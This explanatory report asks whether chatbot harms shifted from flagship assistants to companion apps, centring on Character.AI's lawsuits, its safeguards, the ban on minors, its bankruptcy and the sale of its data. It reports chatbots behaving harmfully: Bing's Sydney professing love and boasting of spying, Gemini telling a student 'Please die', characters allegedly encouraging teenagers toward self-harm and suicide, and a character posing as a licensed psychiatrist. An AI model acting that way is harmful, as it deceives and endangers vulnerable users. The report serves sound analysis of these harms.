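# Did chatbot harms fall or move? Companion apps, smaller developers, and image, voice and open-weight systems

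## What is said to have moved, and how one could tell

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have put chatbots, and related systems that generate pictures or speech, into search engines, phones, social networks, toys, and apps that offer a friend or romantic partner. Serious harm has followed in some cases and is alleged in others. Families have sued over suicides, people have turned photographs of acquaintances into fake nudes, and fraudsters have phoned victims in cloned voices.

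In the first years, the best-known incidents involved the most prominent chatbots of very large companies. From 2024 on, many of the most serious involved companion apps, bots inside social networks, image and voice generators, and models that anyone can download. Harm may have moved to these products as the big assistants became safer, or the new products may have added harm while the older ones stayed as harmful as before. A count of incidents can look much the same in either case.

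### The early scandals

In March 2016, Microsoft unveiled Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that within two days the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets".

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology and became notorious under the name Sydney. The roundup *Bing Unbound* reports that the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other, and boasted to a reporter from The Verge about spying on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. Microsoft attributed the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.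 It then limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

In November 2024, a 29-year-old student in Michigan was asking Google's Gemini for homework help on the problems of ageing adults when it replied with a paragraph that called him a burden on society and ended "Please die. Please." In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called the reply "non-sensical", admitted that it broke company policy, and said it had acted to prevent similar ones.

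The damage in these cases was mostly fright and embarrassment, and the company that ran the system could step in. The same CBS News story also mentioned a much more serious case. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide that February was suing the companion app Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his life. Someone who read about a flagship chatbot's vile paragraph and a death linked to a companion app in the same story could understandably conclude that the serious harm had moved.

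Tay, though, was a bot on a social network, one of the places harm has supposedly moved to, and not a general assistant. Companion chat is also older than the scandals. Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that millions of young people exchanged messages with it, often after a heartbreak or losing a job, and that they often told it they loved it.

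Scandals are also dated from when they become public, which can be later than the first complaint. Fortune (2023) reported a complaint, apparently filed on Microsoft's own website in November 2022, about what seems to be the same behaviour that the public discovered in Bing three months later. A shift in what journalists look for can therefore be mistaken for a shift in harm.

### The products compared

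A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot that a large developer offers for any task. A developer's best-known assistant is its flagship. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika are built for conversation with a persona who plays a friend, partner or fictional character. A bot inside a social network, such as Snapchat's My AI or Grok on X, reaches people who opened the app for another reason, often to see friends' posts.

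Image and voice generators produce pictures and recordings rather than conversations. The person harmed is usually not the user but someone else, such as the woman shown in a generated image or the parent who answers a call made with a generated voice. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's supervision. Microsoft could shorten every Bing conversation because they all ran through its own service, but no one can impose such a change on every copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

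The categories overlap. Grok is a chatbot that also edits images and is built into a social network, and a companion app may use a model from a company that also sells a general assistant. Sorting incidents by the product the person used, rather than by who trained the model, keeps the question close to what users and victims experienced. But an incident "outside the flagships" can still involve a flagship developer's technology.

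### Location, displacement and total

The idea that harm moved combines three claims that need separate evidence. The location claim is that serious incidents now occur mostly outside the flagship assistants. The displacement claim is that restrictions on one product pushed users, and the harm, to other products. The total claim is that harm across all products did not fall. Any of these claims can be true without the others, as some invented counts of serious incidents before and after a change illustrate.

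| Invented case | Flagships | Elsewhere | Location claim | Displacement claim | Total claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything gets safer, the flagships fastest | 60 → 10 | 40 → 30 | true | false | false |
| A flagship's new limits drive a few users away | 100 → 60 | 0 → 20 | false | true | false |
| The flagships get worse | 50 → 80 | 20 → 20 | false | false | true |
| New companion apps find a new public | 60 → 60 | 40 → 140 | true | false | true |
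| New limits drive away half of the harm they remove | 100 → 20 | 10 → 50 | true | true | false |
| Users barred from a companion app turn to a flagship | 50 → 70 | 30 → 10 | false | true | true |

In the last case, a teenager who loses access to a companion character may well open ChatGPT instead. This is easy to overlook because people who discuss harm moving nearly always assume that it moves away from the big assistants. Such a shift is displacement, and it counts against the location claim.

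The figures alone are enough to fill in the location and total columns, but not the displacement column. In the case where flagship incidents fall from 100 to 20 and incidents elsewhere rise from 10 to 50, forty people may have left the flagship and been harmed while using another app. It is also possible that all eighty stopped being harmed, and that forty others who had never used the flagship were harmed while using a new product. Incident databases rely largely on press reports and rarely record what a person used before. Distinguishing between these explanations requires either following individual users or finding a comparison that shows what would have happened anyway.

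### A test from criminology

For decades, police who clear a drug market off a street corner have faced the objection that the dealers will set up around the next one. A guide for police from the COPS Office, the community-policing arm of the US Justice Department, defines displacement as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of a prevention measure. All five have counterparts in chatbot harms. For example, a user can switch apps, or stay on the same app and find a wording that gets round the new filter. The opposite outcome is diffusion of benefits, in which places or targets that the measure did not cover improve as well.

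The guide also separates benign from malign displacement. Displacement is benign if the relocated crime does less harm than the original, for example because there is less of it or because it falls on people better able to bear it. It is malign if the relocated crime does more harm. So a fall in incidents doesn't by itself show that a restriction succeeded. If harm shifted from adults using a general assistant to children using a companion app, the displacement could be malign even with fewer cases.

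Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, devised a measure, the weighted displacement quotient. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, set it out in a form equivalent to this:

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of incidents in the restricted place, B the number in the place they would most probably move to, and C the number in a comparison place that the restriction does not affect. The 0 marks the period before the restriction and the 1 the period after it. Dividing by C removes the effect of changes that were happening everywhere at the time. The bottom of the fraction then measures how well the restriction worked where it applied (negative means that incidents fell), and the top measures the change in the second place (positive means that they rose).

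Suppose that incidents on a restricted app fall from 100 to 40, incidents on the most likely refuge rise from 50 to 80, and the comparison stays at 100. The numerator is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the denominator is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the quotient is −0.5. The refuge gained 30 incidents while the restricted app lost 60, so half of the app's reduction was displaced and the other half was real.

A value of zero means that nothing spilled over in either direction. Between 0 and −1, some harm moved but the restriction still did good on balance, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains. Around −1, the harm that moved cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the restriction did more harm than good. Positive values indicate diffusion, and above 1 the benefit in the neighbouring area exceeds the benefit in the restricted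 area itself.

The result depends heavily on C. If the figures for the two apps stay the same but the comparison doubles from 100 to 200, as it might when the whole market is growing fast, the top becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the bottom 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The quotient is then +0.125, a slight diffusion of benefits. The refuge still went from 50 to 80, but that is less than general growth would have produced. If the comparison had halved instead, the quotient would be −5.5, meaning that displacement far outweighed the gain on the targeted app. A rise in harm on one app after a crackdown on another therefore can't show that harm moved unless there is a comparison.

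Bowers and Johnson also require that crime fell in the target area before any displacement is attributed to a measure. Without this condition, the quotient can suggest displacement where there was none. If the comparison stays constant at 100 while incidents rise from 100 to 120 in the restricted place and fall from 50 to 40 in the supposed refuge, the quotient is again −0.5, although nothing was displaced. For any restricted chatbot, then, the first step is to establish whether harm on it fell.

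Choosing the places takes judgement. The COPS Office guide recommends a refuge that has a logical connection with the restricted place, is of comparable size, and is free of other interventions. Displaced activity is hard to detect in a refuge that is too big, and falls outside the area being measured if the refuge is too small. With chatbots the possible refuges include dozens of apps, and the comparison is harder still, because a product similar enough to serve as C is usually one that displaced users might move to. The guide notes that displacement is sometimes undetectable, for instance when offenders move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, and the same problem arises when users move to an open-weight model on a home computer.

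### What happened after crackdowns and bans

Research on crime prevention gives a more favourable picture of restrictions than folk wisdom does. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting or identity checks that make a crime harder to commit without changing the criminal. The evaluations checked for side effects about 570 times. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of these checks, and diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in crime beyond the measure's target, in 27 per cent. For movement from place to place, the kind most like a change of app, the COPS Office gives 23 per cent for displacement and 37 per cent for diffusion. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, any displacement tended to be smaller than the gain.

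These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers coded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which falls well short of proof of either. About half of the 200-odd evaluations on file included no check for side effects. Still, a separate review of focused policing by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, also found diffusion more likely than displacement.

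Offenders who are blocked in one place may not simply move to another, largely because much offending is opportunistic and finding the next opportunity takes effort. New identification procedures in Swedish banks and shops greatly reduced cheque fraud, and evaluators found no sign of a shift to other conceivable crimes. According to the COPS Office guide, which reports the case, movement should come mainly from people with strong motives, such as addicts and career criminals, and be towards places they already know. Ratcliffe and Breen add that people pushed to a second-best target should, in theory, commit less crime there.

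How far this carries over to chatbots depends on the harm. Voice fraud and fake nudes have offenders in the ordinary sense. A professional fraudster has a strong reason to find another tool, while a schoolboy who tried an undressing app because he saw an advertisement may not bother. With companion apps, the person who moves is often the person at risk, and someone deeply attached to a persona is closer to an addict than to a casual shoplifter in how likely they are to move. Unfamiliarity is also not much of an obstacle when the next app is in the same app store and works the same way.

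In one of the guide's examples, the police close a shop notorious for selling alcohol to minors. According to the guide, young drinkers will probably not just go to the next shop, because most shops refuse them and they may not know which ones don't. This depends on how the other shops behave, just as the effect of Character.AI closing open-ended chat to minors depended on how many other apps would let them in.

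The discussion platform Reddit offers a closer parallel than burglary. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. They were r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump where Reddit stopped most users from posting in February 2020, and r/Incels, a forum of self-described involuntary celibates that Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each measure, fitted a trend line to each period and measured the jump between the lines.

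Daily posts fell from their earlier average by 55 per cent in the Trump community and 73 per cent in the incel community, and fewer newcomers joined either. Those who remained posted more per head because they had already been unusually heavy posters, not because they had become more active. The researchers matched 8,651 users of the Trump site and 286 of the incel site to identical usernames on Reddit, and on average these people posted less than before.

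The worrying change was in tone. On the Trump site, posts that mentioned the group's favourite enemies became more toxic, as scored by an automatic classifier. Among matched users with toxic posts both before and after the move, the toxic share rose by about a third, so the change was not only due to who had migrated. The incels changed much less, and most of the differences in their posts were too small to distinguish from chance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues decline to say whether a smaller but angrier community is better overall, because nobody knows how posts translate into harm offline. They followed only one refuge per community, and some of the incels reportedly regrouped in another Reddit forum, so the true drop in activity may have been smaller than they measured. Their design also has no untouched community to serve as C, so they compare each forum with its own earlier trend.

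Their explanation matters more for chatbots than their percentages. They link the fall in activity to the loss of Reddit's reach, since people no longer stumbled on the forums, and the rise in toxicity to the loss of Reddit's moderators. Looser supervision is just as much a danger for someone who leaves a restricted chatbot for a laxer one. The loss of reach mostly doesn't apply, because a companion app needs only one user, not a crowd, and has a persona ready from the first message. Having to give up a particular character and a shared history may hold some people back. Even so, on this reasoning, one should expect more displacement among companion users than the Reddit figures suggest.

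That expectation is harder to check than it was for Reddit, where both refuges were public websites and anyone with a crawler could count the posts. Conversations with a companion app are private, so anyone estimating B has to combine surveys, download figures and court filings, none of which measures harm directly.

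## Character.AI, from the first wrongful-death suit to bankruptcy

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on chatbots at Google, founded Character Technologies in 2021 and launched the companion app Character.AI the following year. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old user sued the company over his suicide. Two years later the company was bankrupt. Its app still had roughly 12 million monthly users, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, and the company's chief executive told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

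### How the app works

Users create a character by setting its name, voice, description and greeting, and can then publish it for others to talk to, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions fictional and celebrity personas, children's cartoon characters, and characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors.

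A language model generates every character's lines. For each reply, it processes the character's description and the recent part of the conversation, then produces a plausible continuation. A possessive reply is plausible if the character is described as a possessive boyfriend, and another tender reply is plausible after a hundred tender messages. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the user still treats the story as fiction.

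The recent conversation also serves as the character's memory. Old messages eventually drop out of it, but users can mark some to keep, so a character can bring up a quarrel or a pet's name from weeks before. Users who dislike a reply can ask for another, and for a long time users of any age could also rewrite a character's lines. When someone has been away, the app can send a notification in the character's name inviting them back.

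### What a filter for single messages misses

The usual safeguard on such a service is a classifier, a second program that scores each message for sexual content, violence or self-harm and blocks it if the score is too high. If the classifier blocks everything above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a teenager and a character exchange 40 messages a day for six weeks, all 1,680 messages will pass if each scores 0.2. Over those weeks, the character may have declared its love every evening while the teenager stopped seeing friends and kept returning to the subject of death. The classifier misses this harm because it scores each message separately and the harm develops across the whole conversation.

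Lowering the filter's threshold doesn't solve this, because people use the app to write about vampires, wars and doomed romances. A filter strict enough to stop conversations that slowly turn to despair would also stop much of this fiction.

Long use also gives even a good filter many chances to fail. If it catches 99 per cent of dangerous messages and a conversation contains 200 of them, the probability of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent, assuming independent errors. A five-turn limit like Bing's would prevent the long conversations that people use companion apps for.

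A developer can instead monitor accounts, tracking how many hours someone spends with one character or how many days they mention suicide. Character.AI had the data to do this. According to the states' notice to the bankruptcy court, quoted in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, the company collected declared and inferred ages, emotional and health-related disclosures, and patterns of use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that it also assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. A risk score protects a user only if the developer acts on it, for example by ending the role-play or calling a parent.

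### Sewell Setzer and the Garcia suit

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida.

Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, that it had drawn him into sexual role-play, and that other characters had posed as therapists. She said that he withdrew from his friends and from sport, and that the app did nothing effective when he wrote about killing himself. In the last exchange her complaint quotes, he suggested he could come home to the character right away, and it urged him to do so.

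A filter that scored only that final reply would have detected an affectionate invitation. The earlier messages about suicide give it another meaning, but they don't settle whether the app caused his death. The reply also fits a story about two lovers reuniting, and no chat log can show what would have happened to a troubled boy if he had never installed the app.

The company acknowledged that Setzer had been a user and said it was heartbroken, but did not accept responsibility. It told reporters that he had rewritten some of the character's replies and had written the most sexually graphic lines himself. Even if this is true, it addresses only part of the complaint, since Garcia also objected to his dependence on the chatbot and to a design that let a 14-year-old have such a conversation.

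The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims because users have a right to receive what the characters write. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what the app had done to Setzer.

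Conway was not prepared to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output is speech. She allowed Garcia to pursue product-liability claims, the kind brought over a defective car or toy, about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She kept Google in the case on the theory that it might have supplied a component of the product or knowingly assisted its maker. Google replied that it and Character.AI were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app.

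The distinction between design and ideas matters beyond this case because a claim about design can cover weeks of conversation as a whole. If Conway had treated every harmful reply purely as expression, a plaintiff would have had to challenge each reply separately, the way a message filter checks them.

### The other families and the settlements

By then, two Texas families had sued. Their complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, is dated 9 December 2024 and also names Google, its parent company Alphabet and Character.AI's founders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). One family alleged that a character had described self-harm to their 17-year-old autistic son and, after he complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other alleged that the app had exposed a girl to sexualised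 conversations from the age of nine. Neither child had died, and the families asked the court to take the app offline until the company had fixed it. The company declined to discuss the litigation and said it aimed to offer a space that was engaging and safe.

In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, filed another wrongful-death suit. They alleged that she had repeatedly told a character she wanted to die, and that the app did not direct her to help or alert anyone. The company expressed sympathy and said it invested heavily in safety. A New York family sued around the same time.

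Peralta died in November 2023, three months before Setzer and before the company had introduced any of its safeguards. The lawsuit over her death came in 2025, when most of the safeguards were in place, so dating incidents by lawsuit could wrongly suggest that they had failed to protect her. It can also make a whole category of product look as if it is getting worse when lawyers are still working through old cases.

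CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the families' suits. Rallies' *Character.AI to Settle State Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide After $2.7B Google Agreement* adds that the settlements covered cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the parties did not disclose the terms. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether Character.AI contributed to a death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more.

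### From a pop-up to the end of open-ended chat

The company had been changing the app in steps. Around the time Garcia sued, it added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line when they typed certain phrases, a notice after an hour of continuous use, and a more prominent reminder that characters are not real people. Like any filter that checks single messages, the pop-up can miss a risk that shows only across a whole conversation.

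In December 2024, days after the Texas suit, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers, meant to steer away from romantic and suggestive replies. It also stopped minors from rewriting characters' lines, which was how, according to the company, Setzer had produced the most explicit text. But the app relied largely on the age users entered when they registered, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult model.

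In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email for parents that listed how much time their teenager spent on the app and which characters they talked to most. The teenager had to set it up, and it did not include the conversations themselves. It could still show parents a pattern that a message filter misses, such as three hours every night with the same character.

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, lowering the limit as the date approached. It also introduced age assurance, which combined its own estimate of a user's age, based on their behaviour, with checks by an outside firm. Minors could still use characters in other formats, such as guided stories and videos. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling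 these steps "more conservative than our peers". TheWrap later reported that the company had shifted its focus to microdramas, which are very short video serials.

The earlier steps tried to make long conversations with a persona safe for teenagers, whereas this last one ended those conversations. That strongly suggests the company had judged filters, a milder model and emails to parents to be insufficient, although it was facing several lawsuits and also had legal and commercial reasons to act. Where the excluded teenagers went is a separate question, as is whether the exclusion worked, since a minor whom the age check mistook for an adult kept full access.

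### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, according to Rijo. CBS News reports that the state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleged that the chatbots had "preyed on children and led them into self-harm". The state claims that characters encouraged users to cut, starve or kill themselves, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

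Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine took a narrower approach in a petition of 1 May 2026. It alleged that a character had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and had given a fake licence number. A real psychiatrist could give a number when asked, so a model playing one will invent a number to continue the conversation plausibly. The app displays a notice that characters aren't real, but someone in distress has to decide whether to believe the notice or the character.

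The Pennsylvania case is easier to prove than the others. A court would need the chat record and the state's register of doctors, whereas the families who sued had to explain why a child had died. The Pennsylvania case also doesn't depend on the user's age, so closing open-ended chat to minors does not address it.

Character.AI has generally said it takes safety seriously. When 40 attorneys general raised concerns in October 2026, it disputed their description of its practices and pointed to its age checks, content filters, mental health resources and restriction on under-18s, according to Ryan's *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*. By the time it filed for bankruptcy, neither state's case had produced a reported finding on whether the allegations were true.

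### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited high legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable, and potential investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED.

Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because staff and computing cost far more than advertising and subscriptions brought in, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. It would have needed outside money even without the lawsuits, which made that money harder to find. Its collapse is therefore weak evidence that legal pressure alone can remove a dangerous product from the market.

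Mint reports that the company also hoped to settle all the claims against it in a single agreement. A Chapter 11 filing normally halts private lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but not a state's enforcement of its consumer laws. Families who had not yet settled would have to compete with other creditors for the company's remaining assets. The bankruptcy also makes it less likely that the evidence will ever be tested in a public trial.

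Disney made the first offer, bidding $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, not including the app or users' chats. A year earlier, it had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter over characters that copied its own. By the time it bid, Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the former chief executive, and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid. The attorneys general complained that this favoured Disney over other buyers. In early November, the judge let the sale process go ahead but did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

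On 14 November the company chose an opening bid for the app and its records from a different buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered in Delaware the day before. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* reports that the firm offered $10 million in cash, would take over certain obligations, and would receive $350,000 if another bidder won. The company first asked the court to keep the identity of the firm's backer confidential, then named it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

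Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale. It covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The records included conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters that posed as therapists or physicians. The states argued that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026), and that the company's privacy policy promised not to sell personal information for money. But the policy also allowed the company to disclose users' data as part of a sale of the business, according to CBS News.

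On 24 November the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder despite the objection. The firm won the auction on 1 December with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI said that the buyer would keep the app running and would not receive under-18s' accounts or any associated data. When Character.AI announced the result on 2 December, both sales still needed the court's approval. It expected a hearing on 7 and 8 December and completion around the end of the month.

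The states got much of what they wanted for children, but two gaps remain. The exclusion covers only accounts the company has identified as minors', and Rijo reports that the states believe the company may have classified many children's data as adult data. The restrictions on minors are also voluntary, and a purchaser could reverse them, as the Illinois Attorney General points out. The company says the new owner is committed to its safety standards. But most of the people who had applied those standards now work for Disney, and the buyer's original contract required it to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

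### A riskier design or younger users?

Character.AI may have come first in the record because its design was more dangerous than other chatbots', or because more of its users were children. If only age mattered, restricting minors' use would solve most of the problem, and any other chatbot would do similar harm to an equally young audience.

The share of users who are minors is uncertain. Minors hold about 10 per cent of the US accounts. KQED reports at least 2 million children among roughly 12 million monthly users, or one in six, but the 2 million looks very much like the number of US accounts registered to minors. If so, it shouldn't be divided by monthly users, because many of those accounts may be dormant. Any children who gave a false age would make the true share higher than the share calculated from registered ages.

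Minors dominate the lawsuits. Setzer, Peralta and the two Texas children were all under 18. If a tenth of users are minors, the chance that four users picked at random would all be minors is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. This heavy over-representation is some evidence that minors are more vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how much more, because age also affects which cases reach court. Parents notice what happens to a child and can sue on the child's behalf, and lawyers know how a jury will respond to a dead 14-year-old. An adult who comes to harm may live alone and never tell anyone.

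The number of young users can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT had far more of them. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, 59 per cent of American teenagers said they used ChatGPT and 9 per cent said they used Character.AI. Yet the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide came ten months after Garcia's.

This gap is much smaller when measured by time spent. Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on it, according to the company's filings. If that holds for teenagers, nine of them would spend a combined 18 hours a day on the app, and 59 ChatGPT users would match that with about 18 minutes each. So teenagers may have spent similar amounts of time on the two products overall, but two hours with a character who professes love is a different experience from several short requests for homework help.

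That points to design. The two hours are also partly a result of design, since a persona, a shared history and a notification in a character's name all give people reasons to stay. The Pennsylvania allegation also points to design, because it would stand even if every user were an adult. The best reading is that the design created the risk and that young users made it more severe and more visible. If so, an app with the same design and an adult audience should also produce harm, but fewer lawsuits.

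Google's involvement may also have made a suit more worthwhile for the families' lawyers, since a licence reportedly worth $2.7 billion tied the app to one of the richest companies in the world. A similar death linked to an obscure app with an owner abroad might never have reached a court.

### How small was this developer?

Character Technologies was small in headcount and finances, though it had a large audience and investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. It had 86 employees before Disney began hiring them, and its app sold for less than Disney will pay 66 of those people in a single year.

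Character.AI's technology was also closely connected to Google, one of the largest laboratories. The founders had built conversational models there before leaving, and in 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired them. Garcia's suit alleged that Google had participated in the product, which Google denied. The settlement left that dispute unresolved.

The case therefore supports the claim about where harm occurred, since a companion app is not a flagship assistant. But it does little to support the common idea that harm came from amateurs who lacked the big laboratories' expertise. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots.

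## Where minors went after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to them

Teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI on 25 November 2025 could pass as adults and stay, move to another companion app such as PolyBuzz, Talkie, Chai or Janitor AI, or use a general assistant as a companion. They could also talk to a bot inside a social network, make do with the guided stories that Character.AI still offered them, or give up chatbots. Research published in 2026 describes people taking several of these routes, but it doesn't show how many took each.

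Ideally, researchers would survey the same teenagers about the same products before and after the ban. Most of the available research relies on Reddit and Discord posts, which can show where some users went and what the move was like, but not how common it was.

### What surveys and user figures can detect

The most useful baseline is the Pew Research Center's survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 9 per cent said they used Character.AI and 59 per cent said they used ChatGPT. Pew published the results in December 2025, after the ban, but conducted the interviews in September and October, before Character.AI announced it.

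Even an exact repeat of this survey might miss a large migration. Suppose all of the 9 per cent moved to ChatGPT, and 59 per cent of them already used it, the same share as among other teenagers. Only the other 41 per cent would be new users, so ChatGPT's share would rise by just 9 × 0.41, or 3.7 percentage points. Sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 3.6 points between two surveys of this size, so a complete migration would barely be detectable and one half that size would be missed. Detecting it would require asking teenagers how long they spend with each chatbot and what they talk about.

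A move to a small app would be easier to detect. If a third of the 9 per cent moved to an app that 1 per cent of teenagers had used, the app's share would rise to 4 per cent, and a survey of this size would easily detect that. But the questionnaire would have to name the app, and Pew's published figures cover Character.AI and the large assistants, not PolyBuzz, Talkie or Chai.

Later surveys are comparable with Pew's only to the extent that they match its age group and questions. Common Sense Media, a charity that advises families on technology, included 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 in its October 2026 census. Subtracting Pew's percentages from its results would mix the effect of the ban with the effect of including younger children. The JED Foundation, a charity concerned with young people's mental health, surveyed 5,500 students, another population that differs from Pew's.

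App download counts from around 25 November would show how many devices installed PolyBuzz or Chai, but not how old the owners were or whether they had come from Character.AI. They would also leave out anyone who switched to ChatGPT and already had the app.

Character.AI's audience fell from more than 20 million monthly users before the ban (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*) to roughly 12 million by the bankruptcy. If a tenth of users were minors, as with US accounts, excluding all of them would explain only about 2 million of the roughly 8 million lost. Either many adults left too, or the true share of minors was much higher, or the two audience figures measure different things. The fall is consistent with an effective ban, but also with an app that was losing popularity.

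### Staying under a false age

Blake and colleagues, at the University of Sydney, analysed 4,172 posts in which users introduced themselves on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform. Of these users, 2,088 gave an age between 13 and 17, 700 said they were adults, and 1,362 gave no age. Another 22 said they were under 13, although the app's minimum age was 13, or 16 in Europe.

Minors wrote half of all the introductions and made up three-quarters of the people who gave an age, yet only a tenth of US accounts were registered to minors. Much of this gap is probably because keen teenagers are more likely than adults to introduce themselves on a fan server. But the researchers also thought it was easy to sign up with a false age, and anyone who had done so before the ban would already have had an adult account when it began.

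Character.AI could catch such users with the age assurance it added along with the ban, but any age check misses some minors and wrongly flags some adults. Suppose an app has 2 million minors and 18 million adults, and its age estimate catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. Then 200,000 minors keep full access, while 900,000 adults have to prove their age or accept a teenager's version. A stricter threshold lets fewer minors through but flags more adults. To measure these errors, an outside auditor would need a sample of users whose real ages are known.

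Some people leave rather than prove their age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes a Reddit user who, afraid of being hacked or identified, stopped using a platform after it switched them to a restricted mode and asked for a face check. In a company's statistics, an adult who refuses to verify looks the same as a minor the system correctly excluded.

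Another user in the same study copied old conversations into a second account to continue with the same characters. That user wanted to keep the chat history, not get around an age limit, but a minor who opened a new account by claiming to be an adult could do the same.

### Other companion apps, general assistants and social-network bots

Character.AI had many alternatives. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) searched Google's app store and found 152 apps that people could use for companionship, including general assistants that allow open-ended conversation. Of the 152, 79 had at least a million downloads.

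Reddit posts give some idea of which AI companions teenagers used. For *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) collected posts made between January 2023 and July 2026 on two forums for teenagers and six for parents. A language model selected 1,628 posts about young people and AI companions, and its choices agreed well with human coders' choices on a sample. Of these posts, 996 by teenagers and 62 by parents named at least one product.

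| Product | Teenagers' posts naming it | Parents' posts naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 619 (62%) | 25 (40%) |
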